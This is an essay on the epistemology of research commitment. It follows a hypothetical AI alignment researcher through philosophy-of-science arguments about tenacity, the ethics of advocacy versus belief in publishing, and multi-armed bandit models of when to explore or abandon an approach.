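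Jones admits that he would need more systematic evidence. The biochemists may also have been following a custom that researchers don't admit to other motives. Jones replies that people follow the same pattern in all theoretical argument, but the custom could be just as widespread. His idea still gives researchers a useful test. If Noor only endorses reverse-engineering, she could calmly agree when told that she defends it because it is neglected and she has the right skills. If the suggestion upset her, she would probably have started to believe it.

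Fleisher accepts that outsiders may mistake advocacy for testimony, but he thinks the benefits of debate outweigh the confusion. He wants people to learn the difference between a journal and a public statement, and he says researchers should go by their credences when they bet, build things or advise on policy. This division works fairly well for philosophers and historians of dogs, but less well in alignment, where a blog post meant for colleagues may also reach company staff, journalists and officials, and the author of a technical paper may also be advising a government.

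Wesley Buckwalter (2022), in *The Belief Norm of Academic Publishing*, would avoid the problem by expecting authors to believe their central claims when they publish them. Readers have to trust much that they can't check, and he thinks authors will put fewer false claims into the record if they publish from belief, which aims at truth, than from other attitudes. Most philosophers hold everyday assertion to a stricter standard than belief, often knowledge, so it would be strange to ask less of professional researchers. He also suspects that advocacy without belief is easy to abuse, because people start disputes for credit and career advancement as well as for the good of inquiry.

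One objection to Buckwalter's norm is that it would stop people like Ellie from publishing. He replies that she only has to qualify what she writes. Someone who doubts that the universe is a computer simulation, for example, can still publish the claim that there is strong evidence for that idea. The physicist William Henry Bragg seems to have done something similar around 1907, when he argued that X-rays were made of particles. In private he wrote that this was only the best model available, and in at least some papers he hedged his claims to match. Fleisher fears that requiring belief would give researchers a motive to talk themselves into believing their own papers.

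Buckwalter has the better case about what researchers should write, and Fleisher about how they should work. Noor can publish "my tools found the planted lie in 14 of 20 models", which she believes, and add that she gives the approach a 20% chance of working on much more capable systems. She can then make the strongest case for it and answer critics for years. She loses almost nothing by not writing "this will work". Fleisher's first condition allows this, since she can express commitment without asserting that the approach will work. The worry about motivated belief is also weaker if the norm allows her to publish with 20% confidence.

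Buckwalter also doubts that people can keep these attitudes separate. Researchers spend years on topics they care about, and he expects them to end up believing they are right. Fleisher's theory shows that the separation is coherent, but whether people can manage it is an empirical question.

### Faith and "believing in"

Lara Buchak (2012), in *Can it be Rational to Have Faith?*, describes a similar attitude in the philosophy of religion. She argues that faith in a claim requires a person to stop looking for further evidence and act as if the claim is true, but doesn't require more confidence than the evidence supports. Stopping the search seems to conflict with the statistician I. J. Good's theorem that free evidence never makes a decision worse on average.

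The conflict disappears when waiting for evidence is worth less than committing now. Noor thinks there is a 50% chance that her approach can work at all and, if it can, a 40% chance that she gets it working in time. Suppose success is worth 100 and her best alternative project is worth 15. Committing now is then worth 20. If a free test could tell her today whether the approach can work at all, she would go ahead after a yes, which is worth 40, and switch after a no, so having the test would be worth 27.5 on average. But suppose the test takes a year, and the delay cuts her 40% to 20% and the value of the alternative to 10. Waiting is then worth only 15, so she should commit without the test. On Buchak's account, whether faith is rational depends partly on how much is lost by postponing the decision.

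Noor's job is to keep looking for evidence about her approach, but she can stop reconsidering whether to work on it. Buchak (2017), in *Faith and Steadfastness in the face of Counter-Evidence*, argues that faith is useful for this, because people who keep a commitment to act despite some counter-evidence can finish long, risky projects they would otherwise abandon. Ellie's reason for persisting is that it helps her field, while Buchak's is that it lets the person complete something. A researcher could have either reason without the other.

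Buchak's *Faith and Traditions* applies the idea to whole schools of thought. People inside a tradition can look dogmatic and read the same evidence differently from outsiders because they rationally have faith in its core assumptions. This might describe both the people who see AI as normal technology and those who expect it to take over AI research within a few years. On this account, we can't tell from stubbornness alone whether a school has good reasons.

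In *Believing In*, Anna Salamon (2024) describes asking volunteers at a session run by CFAR, an organisation that teaches reasoning skills, to write down something they believed. She expected predictions, but got answers such as "the environment" and "kindness". She first thought they had misunderstood, but now thinks that believing and "believing in" are two useful attitudes. In her summary, beliefs are like bets on outcomes that the belief doesn't affect, while "believing in" something is like backing a Kickstarter project, where the backing helps bring the outcome about.

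For Salamon, believing in a project means investing some effort based on premises that usually differ from one's actual predictions. A team can share these premises even if no member believes all of them. She contrasts this with founders who deliberately hold false beliefs about their start-up's odds, because people can believe in a project and still keep their predictions honest. Believing in a project is close to Cohen's acceptance, but adds caring and a public pledge. But Salamon also thinks someone who believes in a project is predicting a good return on the effort, which is an actual prediction and can be wrong.

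Some of her readers objected that they use the phrase differently. One takes "I believe in you" to mean that the person's success is a good bet. Another feared at first that the idea would spread faster than it deserved and disrupt a community in which people reported what they saw for themselves, though he later found it useful. If listeners disagree about whether a phrase is a forecast or a pledge, speakers will sometimes mislead people unintentionally.

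### What to tell a funder and what to tell colleagues

Suppose Noor writes "this will work" in a grant application, though her credence is 20%. She might call this advocacy, but the funder is deciding how to spend money, and by Fleisher's own rule she should go by her credence in that setting. The funder also needs her actual credence to decide how many approaches to back. If five applicants with independent approaches at 20% all write "this will work" and the funder believes them, one grant looks like enough. One grant gives a 20% chance of success, while five would give about a 67% chance that at least one approach works.

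Experienced funders probably discount promises like "this will work". If they do, the promise deceives nobody, but it is useless, because a funder can't tell an applicant who thinks her approach has a 20% chance of success from one who thinks it has an 80% chance. Applicants who give honest odds then look worse than the rest. Noor would do better to write that she gives the approach 20%, that few others are trying it, and that success would be worth far more than five times the grant. She also can't defend "this will work" as a pledge that helps to make itself true, because her 20% already assumes that she has the money to work full-time.

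Fleisher discusses a harder case about funders, devised by other philosophers, in which an atheist scientist could do valuable research with a grant from a religious organisation that funds only believers. Fleisher agrees with most philosophers that it would be irrational to believe in God for the sake of the grant, but thinks the scientist might rationally endorse theism. Endorsing theism may be rational, but it doesn't entitle the scientist to the grant. Letting the organisation mistake endorsement for belief would be deception, which Fleisher's account of sincerity forbids.

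Noor can truthfully tell colleagues "I am betting on this" if she gives the approach a 20% chance of working, because people make sensible bets at long odds and the sentence describes what she is doing with her time. Colleagues who know the field will hear it as a position to argue with, and she should be ready to defend it. But some will assume she wouldn't spend four years on something she expects to fail. Although that misunderstanding matters little in casual conversation, it matters a lot if a student is deciding whether to spend a doctorate on the same approach, and then Noor should volunteer her estimate. She should also tell people if she drops the approach, since they may be planning around her bet.

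## Philosophical arguments for holding on to a theory

Noor's supervisor could defend his advice without naming a single stubborn genius. Philosophers of science have a general argument for tenacity, which means keeping to a theory in the face of contrary evidence in the hope of developing it to meet that evidence. It comes mostly from a dispute in the 1960s and early 1970s between Karl Popper, Thomas Kuhn, Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend. They disagreed about a great deal, but each thought science needs people who don't give up as soon as the evidence turns against them. Put together, their reasons go roughly like this:

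1. Every new theory meets contrary evidence.
2. Some of that evidence is misleading, often because it rests on faulty background assumptions.
3. A theory's strength shows only after long development.
4. Few people will develop a theory without being committed to it.
5. So some scientists should hold on to theories that the evidence currently counts against.

### Contrary evidence is normal

Popper held that a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would conflict with it. On a simple reading of his view, scientists should drop a theory once they accept such an observation. Lakatos, in *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes*, replied that by this rule scientists would have dropped their best theories as soon as they were proposed. Newton's theory of gravity at first faced many apparent counterexamples, and his followers spent decades turning them into evidence for it.

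Another of his cases is William Prout, who claimed in 1815 that the atomic weights of all pure elements are whole numbers. Chemists kept getting about 35.5 for chlorine. Prout insisted that it was 36, and his supporters blamed impure samples.

But how much a contrary result counts against a theory depends partly on how often good theories meet such results. If true and false theories met them equally often, a contrary result would be no evidence, which can't be right. Suppose that 80% of approaches that eventually work hit a serious bad result in their first two years, compared with 95% of those that never work. One such result should then lower Noor's 20% only to about 17%. If just 30% of the workable approaches had such a bad start, it should lower it to about 7%. Nobody knows the real rates, and Lakatos's cases can't supply them, because he chose programmes that he considered spectacularly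 successful.

### Misleading evidence and who gets the blame

An experiment never tests a theory in isolation. Feyerabend's *Consolations for the Specialist* gives the example of Copernicus's claim that the Earth moves. Testing it required assumptions about the atmosphere, how objects behave on a moving body, and how telescopes affect images. Those subjects are unlikely to all improve at the same time as astronomy, so a good new theory will often clash with results that depend on old mistakes.

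Experimenters also make errors. Dayton Miller repeated the Michelson-Morley experiment, whose original result fits Einstein's relativity, and found disturbances that didn't fit. No one explained them satisfactorily for about 25 years, and the physicist Hendrik Lorentz had given up in despair long before then.

Prout's critics had made a mistake of this kind by assuming that chemical methods can separate any two pure elements. In the twentieth century Ernest Rutherford's school found that atoms of different weights can behave identically in chemical reactions, and ordinary chlorine turned out to be a mixture of two such kinds of atom. The chemist Frederick Soddy compared the older, very precise measurements to finding the average weight of a collection of bottles, some full and some more or less empty.

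Lakatos built a general account of science on this pattern. He describes science as a set of research programmes, each with a "hard core" of ideas that its supporters agree not to give up and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. Noor's hard core might be the claim that a neural network's calculations divide into parts that a person can understand. Her belt would include her assumptions about which tools find those parts and how to plant a lie in a test model.

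The danger is that people can always blame the belt. Lakatos concedes that nature may shout no, but human ingenuity "may always be able to shout louder". He even thinks that a resourceful and lucky researcher can defend a false theory successfully for a long time. His safeguard is to distinguish progressive programmes from degenerating ones. A programme is progressive while changes to it keep leading to predictions of new facts and at least some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating when its supporters only explain, after the event, things that someone else found or that happened by chance.

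Niels Bohr's model of the atom provides an example of each. In 1913 Bohr proposed that atoms give off light when electrons jump between orbits. Alfred Fowler had found spectral lines, apparently from hydrogen, that the model did not allow. Bohr said that they came from helium atoms that had lost an electron, and an experimenter then found one of the lines in tubes containing no hydrogen. Bohr's explanation was progressive because it predicted something that people could check. Some years later, Bohr's followers had a formula for the light from two-atom molecules that didn't fit the data. They replaced *m*² with *m*(*m* + 1), which fitted the data but predicted nothing further. Lakatos calls that change "sadly ad hoc".

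Noor can apply the same test. Suppose her tools find the planted lie in 14 of 20 models, and she thinks they missed the other six because she planted those lies with a different training method. If so, she should be able to predict which of the next 20 models her tools will fail on. If she instead leaves the six out of her paper as unsuitable, she is protecting her core without learning anything.

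### Development takes time

Newton first worked out gravity for a single point-like planet going round a fixed point-like sun, although his own laws forbid a fixed sun. He then let both bodies move, added more planets, gave them size, let them spin and wobble, and finally let them pull on one another. According to Lakatos, observations prompted almost none of these steps. Newton had a plan of development, which Lakatos calls a positive heuristic, and knew that his early versions were false, so he would have learned little from strictly testing the first one. Lakatos calls it "dangerous methodological cruelty" to test a young programme this way.

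Popper accepted a milder version of this. In *Normal Science and its Dangers*, his chapter in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*, he writes that the dogmatic scientist has an important role, because people who give in to criticism too easily never find out how powerful their theories are. The theory that heat is the motion of tiny particles seems to support his view. For decades it lagged behind a rival theory that described heat without saying what it was made of, and it overtook that rival in 1905, when it explained why small grains jiggle in water.

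However, a theory that takes a long time to develop doesn't always need people to hold on to it throughout. The step that saved Prout's idea came from Rutherford's research on a different problem. Lakatos admits that Prout's followers would never have dreamt of building powerful centrifuges to separate elements. Chemists could have shelved the idea in 1860, when the chemist Jean Stas declared it baseless, and picked it up again fifty years later.

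Even Newton's case is open to dispute. Lakatos thinks the mathematics of solid planets delayed the *Principia* by more than a decade. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach thought that Newton found a disagreement with observation, put the manuscript in a drawer, and published about twenty years later, once new measurements of the Earth had removed the problem. If Reichenbach was right, Newton set the theory aside when it disagreed with the data, and the theory still survived.

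A published idea can be shelved and revived later, but a research group's practical skills are lost when its members move on. Noor's approach depends heavily on such skills, so she has more reason to keep going than someone whose approach is a short mathematical argument. Reviving her approach in fifty years would also probably be too late for the AI systems she is worried about.

### Does development need commitment?

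Kuhn made the best-known case that holding on to a theory helps science. Psychologists in the 1950s were linking creativity to traits such as independence, flexibility and open-mindedness, as Kindi explains in *Thomas Kuhn and why radicals need tradition*. In "The Essential Tension", a talk at a 1959 conference in Utah on identifying creative scientists, Kuhn argued that these traits were only part of what scientists need. Scientific training teaches students to solve problems in one agreed way, and he thought that only people with such training can make discoveries that overturn it. He concluded that a good scientist is often both a traditionalist and an iconoclast. He added in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the professional group needs both qualities, but each member need not have both.

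In "The Function of Dogma in Scientific Research", a paper he gave in 1961, Kuhn argued that researchers need a theory to guide their search. Feyerabend quotes the paper's claim that nature is "vastly too complex to be explored even approximately at random". Kuhn thought that a mature science settles on one theory and stops debating the alternatives, so scientists study a narrow range of problems in great depth. He argued that this dogma leads to its own overthrow, because scientists who know exactly what to expect notice when something goes wrong.

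Popper agreed that uncritical scientists exist, but he thought such a scientist was badly taught, "a victim of indoctrination", and a danger to science. He also denied that sciences normally have one ruling theory, pointing to the fruitful debate since antiquity over whether matter is continuous, made of atoms, or some combination of the two. The historian L. Pearce Williams, writing in the same volume, thought that neither Popper nor Kuhn had enough evidence about what scientists actually do. Michael Faraday's papers on electricity from the 1830s look like patient puzzle-solving, but his diary and notes show that he had been testing fundamental ideas about matter and force since 1821.

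Even if Kuhn was right about mature sciences, his argument doesn't help Noor much. It defends a majority who stay loyal to an established theory, and alignment has none. She is in the position of someone proposing a new theory, and Lakatos's arguments fit that position better.

People can also develop a theory without believing it or even sympathising with it. Newton worked out Descartes's rival theory, in which whirlpools of fluid carry the planets round the sun, to show that it contradicted the known planetary orbits. A sceptic may spend a few months on such work but is unlikely to spend ten years on it. Long projects therefore probably need people with some kind of commitment, though pursuing or endorsing an approach may be enough without believing in it.

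### Why tenacity needs rivals

Feyerabend defined the principle of tenacity as advice to pick the theory that promises the most fruitful results and stick to it even when it faces considerable difficulties. He saw that if facts alone are never enough to remove a theory, scientists need some other reason to abandon one. His solution was the principle of proliferation, that scientists should keep inventing and developing alternatives. A rival theory can make the old theory's difficulties stand out and offer a way to solve them. Switching is then consistent with tenacity, because the rival now looks more fruitful.

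Feyerabend thought that physics worked this way in the nineteenth century. Mechanics, the theory of heat, and the theory of electricity and magnetism each had loyal supporters, and the three were incompatible. Special relativity came out of the conflict between mechanics and electromagnetism. If physicists had all settled on one of these theories, as Kuhn's picture suggests scientists do, they might not have seen the problem. Lakatos agreed that a poor record is not enough to eliminate a programme, and thought that elimination also requires a rival that explains the programme's earlier successes and goes on to predict more.

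These considerations make it reasonable for some scientists to hold on, but only if science gains more from the theories they rescue than it loses in work wasted on hopeless ones. Feyerabend partly avoided this comparison. He took the happiness and full development of individuals to be the highest value, and liked his two principles because under them "everyone may follow his inclinations". That is a reason to leave stubborn people alone but not much of a reason to fund them, and it carries little weight if following an inclination takes up scarce researchers' time while companies build systems that nobody knows how to control.

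Lakatos claimed only that there was something to be said for at least some people sticking with a programme until it is exhausted, so that any replacement has to match everything it achieved. Rowbottom generalizes the point in *Kuhn vs. Popper on Criticism and Dogmatism in Science*. Kuhn thought scientists should mostly defend the dominant theory and Popper thought they should attack it, and Rowbottom answers that a group can contain people doing each.

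### When to stop

None of this settles how long to hold on to a theory. The philosopher Zuzana Parusniková objects that Popper gives no objective way to tell how much dogmatism is right, so once he allows some, nothing limits it. Lakatos seems to do better because he can tell a progressive programme from a degenerating one, but he set no limit on how long to keep a degenerating one, and he insisted that a programme that has fallen far behind may still recover.

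Feyerabend thought that this left the standard without content. What looks like decline may be the start of a long advance, so the standard has practical force only with a deadline. But any deadline raises the question Lakatos had asked of Popper: "if you are permitted to wait, why not wait a little longer?" Without a deadline, Feyerabend concluded, the standard rules out nothing and is a "verbal ornament". Kuhn similarly objected that Lakatos had to give criteria that scientists could use at the time.

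Lakatos answered that both critics had confused judging a programme with advising people what to do. A scientist may rationally stick to a degenerating programme until a rival overtakes it, "and even after", but she must not deny its poor record. Playing a risky game is perfectly rational, and "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". All sides must therefore publicly record how well their programmes are doing.

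So Lakatos's standard does forbid Noor to describe five barren years as steady progress. But he also said that journal editors should refuse to publish papers from degenerating programmes and that research foundations should refuse to fund them. Editors and foundations would then need to know when a programme has declined far enough, which raises Feyerabend's question again. Lakatos said that they would have to use common sense. His advice also undercuts the case for tenacity, because researchers who can neither publish nor get funding will not be able to develop a programme for long.

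In 1974 Peter Urbach, with active help from his teacher Lakatos, judged that the programme explaining group differences in IQ by environment was degenerating compared with its hereditarian rival. In 1987 James Flynn published evidence of large rises in IQ scores between generations, which heredity could not explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) notes that Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals, but that this one was still embarrassing. A foundation that had followed the 1974 verdict would have stopped funding the programme that took the lead 13 years later.

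Feyerabend is right that no single time limit suits every programme, but a researcher can still have good grounds for a limit, because waiting means giving up other work. Suppose Noor starts with a 50% chance that her approach can work at all and, if it can, a 20% chance each year of producing a confirmed new prediction. Her chance of getting one in the first year is 10%. Each year without one lowers the probability that the approach can work. After three such years that probability is about 34%, and her chance of a confirmed prediction in the next year is about 7%. After five, the figures are about 25% and just under 5%. If another project would give her a 5% chance each year of something equally valuable, she should switch after the fifth year. With a worse alternative, she should wait longer. Her limit depends on partly guessed figures, but it gives her a reason not to wait a little longer.

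### Private commitment and public evidence

The philosopher Michael Strevens has a more recent account of why stubborn scientists do so little damage. In *The Knowledge Machine* (2020) he argues that modern science depends on an "iron rule" that scientists must settle their disagreements by empirical testing, and that only the results of tests count in their official arguments. A physicist may love a theory for its beauty, for religious reasons or because it is her own, but she can't offer any of these as an argument in a journal article. If she wants to win she has to produce data, and her passion gives her the energy to do it. Strevens thinks it is strictly irrational to ignore considerations such as beauty, which may be relevant to whether a theory is true. But because of the rule, scientists put a great deal of effort into experiments that people would otherwise find too tedious.

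Strevens and Lakatos both rely on a public record to keep private conviction in check. Strevens asks less of the individual, who needn't be honest with herself about the odds as long as she argues from evidence. This looks too lenient, because private commitment also affects which experiments people run, which results they set aside as faulty, and when they decide they have enough data. After the 1919 eclipse expeditions, Arthur Eddington, who was strongly drawn to Einstein's theory, set aside photographic plates that seemed to favour Newton's prediction. He gave a technical reason, a fault in the instrument, as the iron rule required. A less committed astronomer might not have accepted that reason so readily.

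Strevens grants that scientists interpret evidence in partisan ways, but he argues that accumulating tests leave less and less room for such interpretations, until opponents have to agree. Later eclipses and other measurements, for example, settled the question that Eddington's plates had left open. So private commitment is harmless in the long run, provided that people can run plenty of tests and agreement comes soon enough.

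### Keeping score with few tests

Neither condition holds in much of alignment theory. Researchers in agent foundations have few experiments that could show whether their definition of an agent is right. Interpretability researchers can run plenty of tests, but only on today's models. If Noor's tools do well on every model she can access, her public score will look good whether or not her approach will work on more capable ones.

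Physicists have faced the same difficulty for longer. Ribeiro and Videira, in *Dogmatism and Theoretical Pluralism in Modern Cosmology*, accept that science needs some conservatism, since nobody can build on ideas that keep changing. But they think dogmatism thrives where tests are not clear-cut, because people start to mistake their theory for the thing it describes. They cite complaints of this kind about cosmology from as early as the 1930s. As a remedy, they propose the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann's view that every theory is only a picture of nature and that several quite different pictures may be equally good.

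Quantum gravity has many theories and almost no experiments that could decide between them. In *No alternative to proliferation*, Oriti (2017) accepts that physicists in this field must judge theories partly by other criteria, but warns that these are weaker than experiments because bias affects them more easily. He concludes that proliferation, which for him means building full alternatives and not just tolerating them, matters more when tests are scarce. A physicist may still hold tenaciously to one theory, but a field that has tenacity without proliferation becomes dogmatic.

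In such fields, the argument for tenacity is stronger because thin evidence against an approach gives a researcher less reason to abandon it. But it is also weaker because she has less chance of finding out that she is wrong, so her persistence is less likely to end in either success or a well-founded decision to stop. Oriti's remedy is also harder to apply in alignment, because developing many rivals takes people and the field is small. Alignment researchers also can't wait a century for experiments, as quantum gravity researchers can.

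Research programmes can sometimes be scored without experiments. Lakatos judged one that made no predictions about the world, Rudolf Carnap's attempt to build a logic of how evidence supports theories. He asked whether the problems Carnap solved were at least as interesting as the one he started with. Carnap set out to show how facts can partly confirm scientific theories and, in Lakatos's view, ended up writing technical papers about drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each solution looked like progress to people inside the programme, but the original aim got further away, which Lakatos also called degenerating.

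Someone could ask the same about agent foundations, or about Noor. Does this year's result bring anyone closer to knowing whether a powerful AI is lying, or does it solve a problem that exists only because of last year's paper? Insiders and outsiders will often disagree about the answer, so the score is less reliable than a list of failed predictions. It helps if the researcher writes down the aim at the start. In mathematical work, a single counterexample can also show that a proposed definition is wrong. If a definition of "agent" includes thermostats and its supporters didn't want it to, they have learned something without running an experiment.

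### What follows for one researcher

If the premises hold often enough, and the rescued theories are valuable enough to make up for the failures, the argument shows that someone should hold on to some unpromising theories, but not who or which theories. It applies to debate and agent foundations as much as to reverse-engineering, and if twenty good researchers are already holding on to Noor's approach, it gives her little reason to join them. How many such people a field needs depends on how its members share information, and whether Noor should be one of them depends on what her own work would add.

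The argument also gives Noor no reason to raise her credence. She already allowed for the fact that bad results are often misleading when she moved from 20% to 17% instead of to 7%. If she went back up to 20% for the same reason, she would be counting it twice.

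## Exploring and exploiting with limited time

Noor set her five-year limit by comparing what another year might bring with what she could do elsewhere. Mathematicians study this kind of comparison as the multi-armed bandit problem, named after slot machines, once called one-armed bandits. A gambler faces a row of machines that pay out at different rates, and can learn a machine's rate only by playing it. Playing the machine that looks best so far is exploiting. Playing another to learn its rate is exploring, which usually lowers the gambler's winnings because most of the other machines pay less.

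William Thompson worked on a medical version of the problem in 1933. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) explains that he wanted to treat patients as well as possible while learning which treatment was best. Herbert Robbins gave the problem its standard form in 1952 and observed that anyone who wants the best long-run average must never entirely stop exploring, or they may miss the best machine. A researcher has no such long run. If each project takes four months, she will finish about thirty in ten years, so she has to ask whether she has enough projects left to make exploring worthwhile.

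### Rules for trying uncertain options

*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes someone with three options. She has tried the first two a thousand times each, with 600 and 400 successes, and the third only five times, with two successes. She can safely ignore the second, but she has very little evidence about the third, which has about an 18% chance of being better than the first. If she always picks the option that looks best, she will probably use the first one forever and never find out whether the third is better.

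One solution is to use upper confidence bounds. For each option, she works out the highest success rate that is still plausible given the results so far, then picks the option with the highest figure. After a thousand trials, the first option's figure is not far above 60%, but the third's is much higher, so she tries the third. If it keeps failing, its figure drops and she stops.

With Thompson sampling, she draws one plausible success rate at random for each option and picks the option with the highest draw. Her chance of picking each option therefore equals the probability she gives to it being the best, which here is 82% for the first, 18% for the third, and almost zero for the second.

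Too much optimism about uncertain options can be worse than none. Russo and colleagues simulated a website that recommends 100 of 1,000 items to each of 20,000 visitors. A standard version of upper confidence bounds got about 1,220 fewer clicks than perfect recommendations would have, while always picking the items that looked best got 135 fewer. Cutting the optimism to a twentieth reduced the shortfall to 115, and Thompson sampling reduced it to 72.

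The Gittins index gives the best possible choices in a large class of these problems. An option's index is the sure payoff that would make someone indifferent between taking it and trying the option. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) illustrates this with boxes. A player has opened one box and found a prize of 10. Two closed boxes remain, each costing 1 to open, and she can keep only one prize. Box 1 has a 50% chance of holding 14, Box 2 has a 20% chance of holding 18, and each is otherwise empty.

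If she already had 12, opening box 1 would give her a 50% chance of gaining 2, which just covers the cost, so its index is 12. If she already had 13, opening box 2 would give her a 20% chance of gaining 5, which just covers the cost, so its index is 13. So she should open box 2 first, although it is probably empty and its average prize is about half that of box 1. Opening box 2 first, and then box 1 if box 2 is empty, is worth 11.4 on average. The reverse order is worth 11.3, and stopping at once is worth 10.

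A person can follow any of these rules without believing that the uncertain option is better. The player knows that box 2 has an 80% chance of being empty. It is worth opening because, if it is empty, she loses 1 and can still do something else.

### Two approaches and ten projects

Idris, a hypothetical colleague of Noor's, is choosing between two approaches. Approach A yields a useful result in 50% of projects. Approach B is newer, and its success rate would be 80% if its central idea is sound and 20% if it isn't. Idris thinks there is a 40% chance that the idea is sound, so he expects a project in B to succeed 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44% of the time. If he always picks the approach that looks better, he will never try B, and will get 5 useful results on average from ten projects.

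Suppose instead that he tries B once, stays with it if the project succeeds, and otherwise moves to A for good. A success would raise his credence that B is sound from 40% to about 73%, and his expected success rate in B from 44% to about 63.6%. A failure would lower that rate to about 29%. On average, the first project gives 0.44 results and each later one gives 0.44 × 0.636 + 0.56 × 0.5 = 0.56. Ten projects therefore give 0.44 + 9 × 0.56 = 5.48 results, compared with 5.00 for A. Trying B first gives the same expected total as A over two projects, and a higher one over three or more.

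Idris can do better still, averaging 5.65 results over ten projects, if he leaves B as soon as his failures there outnumber his successes. If B is unsound, his first project there still succeeds 20% of the time, and the one-trial rule then keeps him in B for the other nine. The new rule cuts the chance that he is still in an unsound B at the end to about 1%, and it raises the chance that bad luck drives him out of a sound B only from 20% to about 25%.

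The three general rules also favour trying B. B's success rate could plausibly be as high as 80%, so someone who uses upper confidence bounds would try it. With Thompson sampling, Idris would pick B for his first project with a 40% chance, his credence that it is the better approach. The Gittins index depends on how likely he is, after each project, to have time for another. If that chance is 90%, B's index is about 0.67, so he should try B before an approach that he knows works 60% of the time. If it is only 50%, the index drops to about 0.50, and B is barely worth trying instead of A.

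Gittins's result assumes that the chance of getting another project stays the same after each one. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) points out that it therefore doesn't apply when the number of rounds is fixed. But a choice between one known and one unknown option is simpler, and mathematicians had solved that case by 1956. Idris can work backwards from his last project, asking at each step whether B is still worth continuing. The calculation shows that more time should also make him more tolerant of failure. If he has ten projects in total, he should leave B after one failure at the start, but if he has fourteen or more, he should try it at least once more.

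### When he has to learn the craft first

B looks attractive partly because the first project in it is informative, but in many kinds of research a beginner's project fails whether or not the idea is sound. Suppose Idris's first project in B yields no result and teaches him nothing about whether B is sound, because he is still learning its methods. His second project is then the first to test B, and he follows the one-trial rule from there. Ten projects now give 0 + 0.44 + 8 × 0.56 = 4.92 results, slightly worse than A, and B is the better choice only if he has twelve or more projects ahead of him.

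| Projects ahead | A only | Try B once | Try B after one learning project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.50 | 1.56 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 2.50 | 2.68 | 2.12 |
| 10 | 5.00 | 5.48 | 4.92 |
| 12 | 6.00 | 6.60 | 6.04 |
| 20 | 10.00 | 11.08 | 10.52 |

The worst thing he can do is start B and then judge it by the learning project. He would always leave, and would end up with 4.5 results from ten projects, having spent one on training and learned nothing. If he starts B at all, he should commit beforehand to at least two projects. Slow feedback is therefore a reason to fix a longer commitment in advance, though a shortage of time is a reason not to start. Each extra project spent learning the craft adds about nine to the number he needs ahead of him, so if learning takes two projects, B is worth starting only if he has at least 21 left.

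With a more forgiving rule after the learning project, B would be worth starting with ten or more projects ahead, but at ten the margin is small, about 5.07 results against 5.00. A decision this close depends heavily on Idris's 40% credence. Under the one-trial rule with ten projects ahead, he should start B if his credence is above about 43%, so a little wishful thinking could lead him to start it by mistake. Without the learning project the threshold would be about 25%, and the same error wouldn't change his decision.

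Idris probably doesn't know how many projects he has left. If there is a constant chance after each project that he will have time for another, that chance must be above 91% for B to be worth trying under the one-trial rule when he needs a project to learn the craft first, and above 50% when he doesn't. Twelve four-month projects take four years, and alignment researchers disagree about whether they have that long. If better tools cut a project to one month, twelve would fit into a year, so the number of rounds of feedback matters more than the number of years.

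Russo and colleagues give a starker example of why a plan sometimes has to last. A player starts in the middle of a corridor with a reward at one end and nothing anywhere else, and she doesn't know which end has the reward. If she picks a direction and keeps to it, she learns the answer on her first attempt, whichever end she reaches. If she reconsiders at every step, she wanders back and forth, and when the ends are ten steps away she needs roughly a thousand attempts to get her first reward. Noor's friend wants her to look at the evidence every month. That does no harm if she only updates her credence, but if she also chooses her direction afresh each month, she may never get far enough to learn anything.

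### Skill that grows with use

The standard bandit problem assumes that each machine has a fixed payout rate. *Communication and Diversity* (2014), a lecture on models of science, calls this implausible for research methods. A new method often yields more as scientists become familiar with it and the tools improve, then less as its easy applications run out.

*Stochastic Rising Bandits* (2022) distinguishes options whose payoff depends on how often someone has used them from options whose payoff changes as time passes. Noor's skill at reverse-engineering grows mostly with practice, while her tools improve whether or not she uses them.

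Blum and Ravichandran (2024), in *Nearly-tight Approximation Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, study options whose rewards grow the more they are used. In one of their examples, two options improve at the same speed until halfway through the available time, when one stops improving and the other continues, so early results can't distinguish them. Suppose a researcher has ten years, and each option's yearly reward starts at zero and rises by 0.1 for each year she has worked on it, but one of them stops rising at 0.5. Staying with the better option for all ten years gives a total reward of 5, and staying with the worse one gives 3.75. If she starts on the worse one, she can't tell until its reward stops rising, and switching then would lower her total to 2.5, because the other option's reward starts from zero.

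Splitting her time equally between the two from the start also earns 2.5. Choosing one by tossing a coin and staying with it earns about 4.4 on average. When payoffs grow this way, keeping two or three projects going, as Noor's friend recommends, can be worse than committing to one at random. The example is extreme because the worse option is still quite good and its growth stops without warning.

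Where there is some warning, Blum, Garicano and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithm Design and Stronger Guarantees for the Improving Multi-Armed Bandits Problem*, offer a rule for dropping an option. The player estimates the payoff *m* that the best option would reach by the end of the available time *T*. After *t* rounds on an option, she keeps it only if its current payoff is at least

*m* × (*t*/*T*)^α

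and otherwise drops it for good and picks another at random. If *m* is 1, *T* is ten years and α is 1, an option must pay at least 0.3 after three years. If α is 0.5, it must pay 0.5 after two and a half years. A smaller α weeds out poor options faster, but it is safe only if good options make much of their progress early. A slow starter would fail the test, however good it later became.

A player who knows nothing about how the options improve can't guarantee a good result. With 64 options, even the best rule guarantees only about an eighth of what the best option would have earned, ignoring constant factors. If all the options make enough of their gains early that the player can safely use an α close to 0.5, the guarantee rises to about a quarter. These are worst cases, in which most options stop improving early while one keeps improving, and the player has to use each for some time to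 tell which kind it is.

Ravichandran (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology*, uses the same kind of problem to model grit, either as optimism or as tolerance of discomfort. Tolerance fits a calibrated researcher better, because she can put up with poor early results without expecting more from the approach than the evidence supports.

Fryer and Harms (2013), in *Two-Armed Restless Bandits with Imperfect Information*, model a choice between a safe option and a risky one, where skill at the risky one grows with use and fades without it. They prove that the best plan never moves from the safe option to the risky one. Someone who is going to try the risky option should therefore start with it and, if they leave, not come back. Trying it early gives them information sooner, and time spent on the safe option makes them worse at the risky one, but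 not the other way round. Even under the best plan, some people who would have done well at the risky option leave it after a run of bad luck.

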